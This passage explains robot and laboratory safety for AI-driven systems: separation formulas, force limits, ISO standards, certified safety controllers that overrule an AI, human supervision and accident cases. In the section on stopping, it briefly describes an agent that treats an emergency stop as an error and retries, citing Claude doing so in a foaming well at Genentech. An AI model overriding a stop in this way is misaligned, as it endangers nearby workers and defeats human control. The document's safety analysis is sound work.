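The person may keep walking until the robot has stopped, so their speed applies to both the robot's reaction time and its stopping time. The robot moves at full speed during the reaction time and then covers its stopping distance, S_s.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and C and Z add up to 0.30 metres. The minimum distance is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 1.19 metres.

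If the system instead relied on an AI model that took an extra second to recognise the person, the minimum distance would be 3.79 metres. The table also shows a robot that moves at a quarter of the speed and brakes at the same rate.

| Robot's speed | Reaction time | Person walks | Robot moves | Margins | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.64 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m | 1.19 m |
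| 1.0 m/s | 1.1 s | 2.24 m | 1.25 m | 0.30 m | 3.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.1 s | 0.28 m | 0.03 m | 0.30 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.1 s | 1.88 m | 0.28 m | 0.30 m | 2.46 m |

Slowing the robot doesn't make up for slow detection, because the person's walking accounts for most of the extra distance. Few laboratories have room to keep everyone 2.46 metres from a robot, let alone 3.79.

This is why engineers keep detection and stopping separate from a slow model. A laser scanner connected to its own controller can stop the arm in a fraction of a second, however long the AI takes to decide where to put the flask, so the AI's decision time isn't part of the formula.

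The result is only as accurate as the numbers put into the formula. A person running at 3 metres per second would need 1.75 metres instead of 1.19. A heavy load can also lengthen the robot's stopping distance, so the installer should measure that distance with the heaviest load at full speed.

A robot that stops every time somebody walks past won't get much done, so the controller may slow it down first. In the example, the robot has to start slowing when the person is about 1.4 metres away. If it starts at 1.19 metres, then by the time it has slowed to 0.25 metres per second, the person will be closer than the 0.61 metres it needs at that speed.

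### Limiting the force of a collision

Workers can't keep their distance from a robot when they have to hand it a part or guide its arm. Power and force limiting allows contact below set limits on force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 sets these limits by body part, based on when contact starts to hurt. For the chest, it allows a sustained force of 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that for a brief impact. The limits for the skull and face don't double for brief impacts.

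A simple model shows how the force limit becomes a speed limit. If the body acts like a spring, the energy of the collision compresses it, and the peak force is:

F = v · √(m · k)

Here v is the speed of the collision, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m is an effective mass that combines the moving part of the robot with the part of the body it hits. If a robot part with a mass of 10 kilograms hits a 40-kilogram torso, m is (10 × 40) ÷ (10 + 40) = 8 kilograms. With a chest stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, a collision at 1.0 metre per second produces about 450 newtons, well above the 280 newtons allowed for a brief blow. The robot would have to slow to about 0.6 metres per second to stay within that limit.

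A low speed doesn't prevent crushing, though. If the robot pins somebody against a bench, its motors can keep pushing, so it also has to limit their force or detect the contact and reverse.

Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more damage over a small area. A force of 140 newtons produces 14 newtons per square centimetre through a flat pad of 10 square centimetres, but 1,400 through a sharp corner of 0.1 square centimetres. An arm that is safe with a padded gripper may therefore be dangerous when it picks up a needle or a broken flask.

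Safety is harder to check when a learned policy controls the robot. If a robot repeats one fixed path, an engineer can find the places where it might hit or trap someone and measure the force at each. A robot controlled by a vision-language-action model may take a different path every time and pick up objects that nobody tested. The engineer then has to limit the robot's speed and force everywhere it can reach, and restrict what it may hold.

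### What the 2025 standards cover

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the parts the robot handles and the surrounding cell. The division makes sense because an object in the gripper, such as a needle, can be more dangerous than the arm itself.

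The 2025 revision incorporated much of ISO/TS 15066. The Robot Report lists the specification's former requirements for robots in "collaborative applications" among the changes to Part 1. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, ISO/TS 15066 will also eventually become a separate standard. ISO (2025) still describes it as a complement to Part 2. The name ISO/TS 15066 will therefore probably remain in use for some time, although new installations should follow the 2025 standard.

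According to ANSI, the American standards body, Part 1 also now divides robots into two classes with different requirements for their safety functions, and specifies how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot. It adds cybersecurity requirements where they affect safety. These matter for a robot that takes commands from an AI over a network, because an intruder on that network might be able to change the robot's speed limit.

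Part 2 can apply to laboratories. It excludes medical uses, but ISO doesn't count laboratory automation as one. However, it doesn't cover hazards from explosive atmospheres, dangerous loads such as acids, the processing of materials, or the travel of a mobile platform.

### Why a learned policy is hard to certify

Stopping the robot when a person comes too close is a safety function, so engineers must show that it is reliable enough. A common requirement for robots is Performance Level d of the machinery standard ISO 13849-1, meaning less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

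This would be hard to show for a neural network by testing it. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million hours, a team would need about 3 million hours of testing without a failure. That would take 342 years with one robot, or about four months with 1,000 robots, working day and night. HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 trials are far too few. The tests would also have to include the rare situations in which the network is likely to fail, and retraining could change its behaviour enough to make the old results useless.

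Engineers can assess ordinary safety equipment without testing it for 342 years because they know how a relay can fail and roughly how often. They can calculate the risk and add a second relay in case the first one sticks. This doesn't work with a neural network, because a second copy would make the same mistake on the same image.

Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, explains the problem by contrasting traditional robots, which are "deterministic", with AI-driven ones, which are "probabilistic". The contrast is useful but a little too simple. Many neural networks always give the same output for the same input, but their safety is hard to check because nobody can list every image a network might receive and test what it does with each. A deterministic program can also kill someone while running exactly as its programmers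 wrote it.

AI may become easier to certify when it has a narrow task, such as detecting people. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that the testing company SGS Fimko had certified its MR-1 robot arm under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. The arm operates without a fence, detecting nearby objects and adjusting its speed, and the company says it has 47 safety functions, all at Performance Level d. Mantis credits "Physical AI" but doesn't explain whether the certified functions contain a learned model. The announcement is therefore good evidence that a fast arm can have certified detection, but not that a neural network can be certified.

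The MR-1 can move at up to 10 metres per second and has a reach of 0.9 metres. With the 0.1-second reaction time from the earlier example, it would travel a metre before it started to brake. It would have to react much faster, or slow down well before anyone came within reach. The announcement gives no reaction time or stopping distance, and a buyer would need both for the separation formula.

### Letting a simple controller overrule the AI

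A laboratory can use an uncertified AI if a certified safety controller supervises it. The AI sends its movements to the robot's normal controller, while the separate safety controller reads the scanner and measures the arm's actual speed and position. If a person comes too close or the arm exceeds its speed limit, the safety controller stops the arm regardless of the AI's commands. This works much like the barrier filter on the heater, except that the safety controller usually only slows or stops the robot rather than calculating a corrected movement.

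The safety controller doesn't depend on why the AI moved the arm, so engineers can certify the controller once and let the laboratory retrain the AI without repeating the whole process. They still have to check whether the new policy makes the robot carry heavier objects or work in a different area, because either could change the stopping distance or the places where the robot might trap someone.

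A scanner that detects only that something is close can't distinguish a person from a trolley, so the robot will sometimes stop unnecessarily. Robot companies want to avoid this by using more detailed information. Amit Goel of Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the company's new safety system for humanoids interprets sensor data about hazards and lets the robot keep working when conditions are safe. He said that "the safety brain and the functional brain need to talk to each other often". Fort Robotics makes controllers that combine information from several sources, such as a person's location and pose.

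Better information could make robots safer and more productive, but it also brings back the certification problem. If the system lets the robot continue because a model has recognised a trolley, the model is part of the safety function. If the model mistakes a crouching person for a trolley, the robot could injure them.

A sensible compromise is to let the AI add restrictions to the robot's motion but never relax the certified ones. For example, a model might detect that somebody is carrying a tray of glass and send a command to halve the robot's speed. If the model is wrong, the laboratory loses a few seconds. The safety controller should ignore any model command to exceed the certified speed limit.

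The safety controller wouldn't stop the arm from pouring acid over the edge of the bench. Protecting workers from such a spill requires a separate limit on where the robot may tilt a container, or an enclosure that contains the liquid.

### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

All of this assumes that a stopped robot is safe. An arm bolted to a bench has brakes that can hold it still when the power goes off. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to keep its balance, so cutting the power may make it fall, even if it was only standing still.

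Some humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). Neura Robotics' 4NE1 weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms) and can release about 700 joules when it falls, assuming its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor. The arm in the collision example, with 10 kilograms of moving mass, had only 5 joules at 1.0 metre per second.

The risk of a fall also increases the separation distance needed, because a robot 1.8 metres tall could land on somebody 1.8 metres away. Adding that to the 1.19 metres gives about 3 metres, before allowing for how far the person might walk while the robot falls. An emergency stop that cuts the power immediately could therefore make the robot fall and injure the person who pressed it.

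A better stop would make the robot sit or crouch before the power goes off, but this requires working motors and a working controller, and a fault in one of them may be the reason for the stop. David Reger, Neura's founder, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the 4NE1 tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. The design is promising, but Reger was describing what the company had engineered, not test results. A complete loss of power would be a harder test than a failed knee.

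Other companies avoid the problem. Dexmate gives its robots wheels and puts the battery in the base, which makes them much harder to tip over. Agility's robots work in an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage. The cage is probably the most reliable solution available today, though it prevents the robots from working side by side with people.

Existing standards leave a gap here. According to the proposal BSI published for a new standard, ISO 3691-4 for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while work on standards lagged behind the technology.

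ISO 25785-1 should fill part of that gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. According to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the industry had trouble agreeing on what counts as a humanoid, so the committee grouped the robots by how they balance. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard in February 2026.

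In June 2026, ISO still listed the standard as a committee draft at stage 30.20, which means the committee had begun its consultation on the text. Work officially started in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, so publication should come around May 2028. Until then, manufacturers can't certify a humanoid to the standard, but they can use the draft and their own risk assessments.

The draft applies only to workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access, and it doesn't cover hazards from loads such as acids. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so it could cover a humanoid when it walks by itself but not when a person steers it by remote control. The word "solely" suggests that the standard would apply when a person and an AI steer together. A second part, on how to install these robots safely, is still to come.

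### Deaths around conventional robots

The best records of how robots kill workers are about ordinary industrial robots. A 2024 analysis of data from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), cited by Manufacturing Dive, found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022. These accidents caused 93 injuries, including amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso.

Wanda Holbrook, a maintenance technician, died in July 2015 at a Michigan factory that made trailer hitches. Walls that could be raised and lowered divided the production line into zones. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan's *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2021) sets out the likeliest course of events, on which both sides agreed:

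1. A robot in zone 150 reached over a lowered wall into zone 140 for a welded hitch. The hitch was out of position, and the robot stopped with its arm across the wall.
2. Holbrook entered zone 150, which shut down that zone. The wall between the two zones couldn't rise because the arm was in the way.
3. She needed to get into zone 140 to free the robot. The procedure was to leave, request entry at that zone's door and wait for a green light, but she climbed over the wall.
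4. Since nobody had opened the door to zone 140, its robots still had power, and the wall between it and zone 130 stayed down.
5. She moved the stuck robot. Sensors in zone 140 then apparently registered a full fixture as empty, which could happen if a part shifted by four millimetres.
6. A robot from zone 130 brought in another hitch and crushed her against the one already there.

The court did not establish why she climbed over, and it said only that the sensor error appeared to have happened. The parties settled confidentially midway through the trial, according to Bloomberg Law, so there was no verdict on fault.

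The line's controller was a conventional programmed computer with no AI, and it appears to have followed its program throughout. Its safety logic depended on doors, so it could not protect a person who entered another way. The wall was also easy to climb, because a platform in zone 150 left only 37 inches (94 centimetres) to get over. Within hours of her death, the line was reprogrammed to shut down all the zones involved when anyone opened a single door. That change would probably have saved her, because she had opened the door to zone 150. A sensor that detected people inside zone 140 could also have saved her.

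Regina Elsea, aged 20, died in 2016 at an Ajin USA car-parts factory in Alabama. She had entered a robot cell to deal with a sensor fault when a machine started up and a robot arm struck her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case* reports that nobody in the cell had followed the lockout procedure, in which workers cut the power and lock it off before going in. In the 15 minutes before the accident, workers had entered cells without it at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors had done so twice themselves. Ajin pleaded guilty to a wilful safety violation for failing to enforce lockout.

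Two shorter OSHA records show other ways a person can end up inside a robot's area with the power on. In March 2018, a worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the robots to watch them run. Two cycles went normally. During the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area, and the arm came down and killed the worker, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*. In February 2019, a worker who was troubleshooting a laser entered a machine and closed the interlocked door behind them. The robot arm ruptured the worker's intestines, according to The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*. The interlock could not distinguish this from the usual case, in which the door is closed and people are outside.

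In all four cases, somebody was fixing a problem rather than doing normal production work. AI-driven robots will also need people to step in, at least while they are learning. A robot that recovers from its own faults could reduce how often anyone has to enter the cell. But an AI that keeps retrying after a failure could move the arm just as a technician reaches in. Padlocking the power switch off would prevent this, since the AI can't remove a padlock by sending a command.

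### Claims about AI-driven and humanoid robots

None of these accidents involved a learned policy, and the evidence from recent cases that mention advanced robots is much weaker. Humanoid makers told the Wall Street Journal that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by one of their robots. The companies have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because few humanoids work close to people yet. The same article mentions videos of a humanoid dancing uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicking a small child during a performance in China. A video can show that a robot hit someone, but not whether a learned model, a fixed dance routine or a person with a remote control caused it.

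Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He says he warned them that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). He also claims that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door (The Rundown Robotics). Figure AI denies the claims and says it dismissed him for poor performance.

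These are allegations, and the reports don't describe any injury to a person. If the refrigerator incident happened as he describes, it would show that the robot could exert a dangerous force, which is a good reason to limit that force or keep people away. But a faulty joint or sensor could cause the same movement, so the incident wouldn't show that the AI was responsible.

A lawsuit against Tesla and the robot maker Fanuc has even less to do with AI. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, alleges that an industrial robot's arm struck him and knocked him unconscious in July 2023 while he was helping an engineer take the robot apart. He is seeking $51 million. According to his complaint, the arm suddenly released as the engineer tried to remove a motor at its base. If so, the accident likely happened because nobody had properly secured the arm before the work began, and a safer AI model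 would not have prevented it.

As more AI-driven robots work near people, investigators will need to distinguish these causes, so a robot should keep separate records of what the policy commanded, what the safety controller allowed and how the joints moved. If the policy commanded a slow movement and the arm swung fast, the fault was probably in the hardware or the controller. If the policy commanded the fast swing and the safety controller allowed it, the policy's command was bad and the safety limit was too loose or failed.

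## Watching, stopping and taking over

A safety controller can stop a robot arm in a fraction of a second when somebody walks too close. It doesn't react to a failed coolant pump across the room or a sample in the wrong vial, so laboratories and factories also rely on a person who watches and steps in. The protection that person gives depends on how fast they can respond and how fast the process gets out of control.

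### Five steps against the clock

A supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand the cause, decide what to do, act, and confirm that the equipment responded. People easily skip the last step. Software may show "pump on" because it sent the command, even if the pump is jammed, so the supervisor should check that coolant is flowing again.

Suppose a vessel holds a heat-releasing reaction at 60 °C, and a pump circulates coolant around it. The pump fails at 2 a.m. The reaction starts to warm the vessel by 2 °C per minute, and at 90 °C the mixture begins to decompose dangerously. Many reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 °C rise. If this one does, and plenty of the starting materials remain, the vessel reaches 90 °C in a little over six minutes, compared with 15 minutes if it kept warming at 2 °C per minute.

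Suppose a factory robot leaves a bag hanging over the edge of a box, and the box will reach the lid-closing machine in 20 seconds. The times in this table are invented but plausible, and both cases start with an alarm.

| Step | Chemist asleep at home | Operator beside the packing line |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | 4 min | 2 s |
| Understand the fault | 5 min | 5 s |
| Decide what to do | 2 min | 3 s |
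| Act | 1 min | 2 s |
| Confirm the response | 2 min | 3 s |
| Total | 14 min | 15 s |
| Time the process allows | 6 min | 20 s |

The operator acts just in time. The chemist has 18 times as long but acts about six minutes too late. That laboratory needs an automatic response to a failed pump, and the phone alert can only call someone to deal with what follows.

Time matters much less when the process can wait for the person. *Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025) describes a pilot in which people told robots in ordinary language what to do with an electric-car battery, then approved an ordered list of objects before anything moved. The robots waited for that approval on all 14 requests. The average time to action was 198 seconds, which is acceptable for a stationary battery but would be too slow for the packing line.

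### Watching for something that rarely happens

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people with a job they are badly placed to do. The machine takes over the routine work, and the operator has to watch for rare faults and then handle the hardest situations with little recent practice. According to the vigilance experiments she cites, when very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention on it for more than about half an hour, which is a small part of a night shift.

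Making the operator write down readings doesn't solve this, because people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to monitor for unlikely faults, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks. The laboratory's system can send a regular "all well" signal to a separate device, which sounds an alarm when the signal stops.

Automatic control can also hide a developing fault. If the coolant pump slowly weakens, the temperature controller opens its valve further to compensate, and the vessel stays at 60 °C. The temperature starts to rise only once the valve is fully open. An alarm on the valve's unusual position could therefore come hours before an alarm on the temperature.

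In their research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention. A chemist who watches an agent's campaign while writing a paper is in this position, having used the agent mainly to free up time for the paper.

Experience affects when people step in. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot exploring four tunnels. Every participant saw the same recorded run and could intervene once. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, often when the robot stalled or came close to an obstacle. People with more experience gave it longer to recover by itself and intervened closer to when it actually got stuck.

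Waiting does little harm when a robot is in a tunnel, and it avoids needless interruptions, but with the overheating vessel it could use up the six minutes. Only five of the 27 participants were experienced, and each run contained a planned failure, so the experiment is better evidence of people's judgement than of whether they would still be watching after a quiet night.

### Taking over without warning

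People who control a process by hand build a picture of what it has been doing and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over so that they could form this picture. Someone who takes over because of an alarm has to act without this picture.

At the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders, people sometimes have to step in during the night. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that work halts after a fault such as a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a missing ingredient, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem.

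This arrangement is reasonable when a halt only causes a delay. But the student sees only what the cameras show and cannot clean up a spill remotely. Remote access also should not let them restart a robot while a colleague is inside its working area, so a switch at the machine must be able to override the remote command.

*Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) describes software that allocates a nursing robot's failures between two people, one at a screen and one beside the robot. In its user study, 20 participants worked in pairs. The developers rated the failures by their physical demands, mental demands and urgency. A laboratory could rate its alarms the same way to decide which should wake the student and which need somebody in the building.

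Much of the research on slow takeover comes from simulated driving. People who have been doing something else need time to take back the wheel, and the same should be true of people who supervise laboratories, but the measured times don't transfer. A driver already sits at the controls, sees the hazard through the windscreen and knows to brake or steer. The student has to find out which of several machines has failed before considering what to do.

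*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes research on pilots in which automation weakened diagnosis more than manual skill. This evidence is closer to the laboratory case in one respect, because a remote laboratory supervisor's work is mostly diagnosis. However, pilots regularly train and requalify on simulators, and few chemists do anything similar.

Bainbridge was more pessimistic about manual skill. She cites studies of process plants in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing above and below the target. An experienced operator who only watches for a long time may become inexperienced again. She wrote mainly about process industries, so her argument applies more directly to a chemical reactor than the driving research does. But a chemist who has only ever supervised an agent lacks the manual skill that her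 operators had usually gained by running their plants by hand before automation.

### When stopping makes things worse

A supervisor who doesn't understand a fault will naturally want to stop everything. This is usually right for a conveyor belt, but cutting the power doesn't stop a chemical reaction.

If the emergency button also cuts the coolant pump, pressing it causes the same failure that overheated the vessel in the earlier example. Stopping the stirrer can be just as bad. Suppose a second pump adds a reagent at 2 millilitres per minute, and each millilitre releases enough heat to warm the vessel's contents by 1.5 °C. Normally the reagent reacts as it arrives and the coolant carries the heat away. If the stirrer stops for ten minutes while the reagent pump keeps running, 20 millilitres can collect in a separate layer. Restarting the stirrer then mixes in the whole layer at once, which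 could heat the vessel from 60 to 90 °C within seconds. The supervisor should stop the reagent first, keep the coolant running, and get expert advice before touching the stirrer.

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop:

| Stop category | What happens to the power | A robot arm carrying a flask |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It goes off immediately | The brakes clamp on abruptly, and a gripper that needs power may drop the flask |
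| 1 | It stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The arm slows under control, but the same gripper may still drop the flask afterwards |
| 2 | It stays on after the machine has stopped | The arm stops and keeps hold of the flask |

The standard requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, both of which end with the power off, because a machine that still has power could move again if its controls are faulty. Category 2 leaves the power on and suits an ordinary pause. A laboratory that wants its robot to keep hold of a flask during an emergency stop can fit a gripper with a spring that keeps it closed without power.

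These categories describe how a machine stops moving. They don't establish whether the stopped process is safe, and a stirrer can meet the standard perfectly while the reagent builds up beside it. Each process therefore needs its own safe state:

| Process | What to stop | What to keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Warming a stable solvent | Heater | Condenser that catches the vapour |
| Adding a reagent to a heat-releasing reaction | Reagent feed and heater | Stirrer and coolant |
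| Carrying an open flask of acid | Movement of the arm | Grip on the flask |
| Spinning samples in a centrifuge | Motor | Door lock, until the rotor is still |

A plan that depends on the coolant also has to cover its loss, perhaps with a second pump on a separate supply or a cold liquid that flows in by gravity. The laboratory should then test the whole sequence, since a stop that nobody has used, like the one in the Toronto campaign, may not work when it is needed.

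Bainbridge offers a way to decide how much of this to leave to people. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. If the process can safely wait several minutes, a person can diagnose the problem and shut it down by hand. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. By this test, an AI-run laboratory can leave a jammed sample rack, but not the failed pump, to the student in bed.

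Releasing an emergency stop button must not restart the machine. A person should have to give a separate start command. An agent should not be able to give that command, because it may treat the stop as another error and retry, much as Claude kept retrying in the foaming well at Genentech.

### Failures that raise no alarm

The faults that wake the A-Lab's students are easy to notice because the robots stop. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists problems that can ruin an experiment while everything keeps running: silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, mixed-up samples and ambiguous instructions. If a robot swaps two vials, the instrument will measure both correctly but record each result under the wrong name. The paper proposes that instruments report evidence that software can check, and that people verify and interpret the results.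 For example, scanning each vial's barcode immediately before measuring it could catch a swap.

People can take a long time to catch a problem of interpretation, as the A-Lab's best-known results show. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reported that the laboratory made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. It identified them by X-ray diffraction, which reveals how atoms in a crystal are arranged. Other researchers then questioned whether the diffraction patterns identified the compounds correctly and whether the compounds were new.

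More than two years later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) reworded the claim of novelty in *Author Correction*, explaining that they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They re-analysed the diffraction patterns for the remaining 40 by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion for 36 and finding the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. Reviewers checked the new analysis.

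The software was right in at least 90% of the 40 cases, which is better than the word "correction" suggests, and it may also have identified the four inconclusive compounds correctly. The group that built the platform did the re-analysis, but the review gives some independent assurance. The weakness was that the published manual checks came only after outsiders objected. The laboratory uses each result to choose its next experiment, so a doubtful identification can affect later work within hours.

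A person who reviews results promptly may still approve wrong ones. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied something similar in *Looks Fine to Me*, with 36 people and a coding agent. Each person completed six programming tasks, and in two of them the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that those checks covered only basic functions.

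Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57% and beginners 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this holds in laboratories, a manager should choose supervisors who know the chemistry over those who are only used to working with agents.

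People miss openly dangerous actions too. In Anthropic's test of approval requests, participants blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, according to Hyrax. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of them and, unlike the participants, didn't get worse over a session. A laboratory can't use the same classifier as is, because it learned to recognise dangerous computer commands, not dangerous mixtures. But the comparison suggests using software for repetitive checks and saving people's attention for unusual ones.

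Findings from programming probably understate how hard it is to oversee laboratory work. A programmer can rerun suspicious code in seconds, while a chemist who doubts a result may have to use up another sample. However, a chemist at the bench may notice an odd colour or smell, cues that code doesn't provide. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes more broadly that most experiments on human oversight rely on artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. None of the studies above followed someone supervising a real chemical process overnight.

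### Alarms that ask for a decision

Alerts can spare people the watching they are bad at, as long as there aren't too many. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 people who supervised a real four-legged robot while checking the objects it had detected. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one of them without alerts. In another, a fixed rule raised an alert if the robot barely moved for 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10. In the third, a neural network sent a request for help when it predicted that the robot would make little progress alone and that a person's help would be worthwhile.

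| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored 14% more with learned alerts than with the fixed rule, and people received about a third fewer interruptions. Recovery took 11 seconds instead of 14, but that could be due to chance. The participants were mostly novices, and ten minutes is far shorter than the half-hour after which attention fades.

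A laboratory shouldn't use this method for hazard alarms. The network learned to send help requests when they would increase the explored area, so it could send none in situations where people had seldom been useful. An overheating vessel should trigger an alarm every time, even if people's earlier responses to that alarm didn't help.

The participants were free to ignore an alert. A hazard alarm can instead require a decision and show what will happen without one: "Coolant flow lost. The reagent feed will stop in 30 seconds unless you keep it on." If the supervisor is asleep or busy, the safer outcome happens by default. The supervisor also has less to work out than with a flashing light. The argument for this design is strong, but it is based on the timing of the five steps, not on a trial.

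### Checkpoints and planted faults

Planned checkpoints suit the silent failures, because somebody looks even when nothing seems wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the final output, and must supervise agents while they work. At the A-Lab, an expert could have examined a random sample of diffraction patterns every few days. Checking 10 of the 40 would have given a 70% chance of including at least one of the four that later proved inconclusive. The expert would still have had to recognise the problem, and Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest allowing enough time for that.

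Telling people how they did may also help. After the first three programming tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

Another idea is to plant faults deliberately to keep supervisors alert. The coding experiment gives this some support. When a hidden defect came immediately after an obvious failure, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six people, but it suggests that the extra care wears off quickly, in which case planting one fault a month would achieve little.

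Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because the operator will stop trusting it. She cited a study in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

Laboratories can avoid most of this by planting samples with known answers and leaving the equipment alone. Analytical chemists already run control samples to detect drifting instruments. If the agent misidentifies a known compound labeled with a coded name, the supervisor should catch the error. This kind of test doesn't teach people to expect a broken machine, and it can also reveal contamination and mix-ups that no alarm covers.

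### Practice, and fewer machines

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. Decent evidence supports handing control back from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency and reproduces the effect in a computer model of human performance. But much of the underlying research used simulated cockpit tasks, in which people took control for minutes at a time. A chemist might instead prepare and measure one sample in ten by hand and also compare the results with the robot's.

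Practice has to include faults. Bainbridge says a simple simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but training people to react quickly and accurately takes a realistic one. Nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, so training should also cover general strategies for finding out what is wrong. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because their supervisors get the least practice in ordinary work, though the expense is hard to justify when a machine rarely fails.

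All these measures help less if one person has to supervise too many machines. In the system that *HELP* (2026) describes, two people typically supervise twelve robots during training. One walks the floor, resets the robots and uses a small keyboard to flag any that are about to fail. The other wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the flagged robot's camera and steers it. The person steering doesn't have to walk between robots, and the person who has been watching them decides when one needs help. A late takeover in this system mostly loses some training data, so the ratio is a poor guide to how many robots two people can supervise when the robots handle acid.

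On the packing line, the operator's load grows quickly as robots are added. Suppose each robot needs help once every ten minutes and each call occupies the operator for 15 seconds. With four robots, about one call in 13 comes while the operator is busy with another robot. With twelve, more than one in four does, and in about half of those cases help arrives after the 20 seconds have run out. Yet the operator of twelve robots is busy for only 30% of the shift, so a manager could easily conclude that the operator can handle a few more.

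## Who is responsible when something goes wrong

If the operator of twelve robots reaches a fault too late and somebody gets hurt, the operator is the easiest person to blame, even though a manager decided how many robots one person should watch. Being responsible can also mean deserving blame, having to pay, being open to punishment by the authorities, or having to stop it happening again, and even in a small accident each of these can fall on a different party.

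### One burn and six parties

The accident below is invented. It happens in a company's development laboratory, where an AI agent runs the work and a robot arm carries flasks between a heating plate and an analyser.

1. An outside firm, the integrator, connects the equipment and writes the driver. The specification limits the plate's surface to 120 °C, but an engineer types 210.
2. The plate has its own adjustable cut-out. The maker ships it set to 250 °C, and the manual tells buyers to lower it to suit their work. Nobody does.
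3. The laboratory accepts the installation after checking that the plate heats. It doesn't test the limit.
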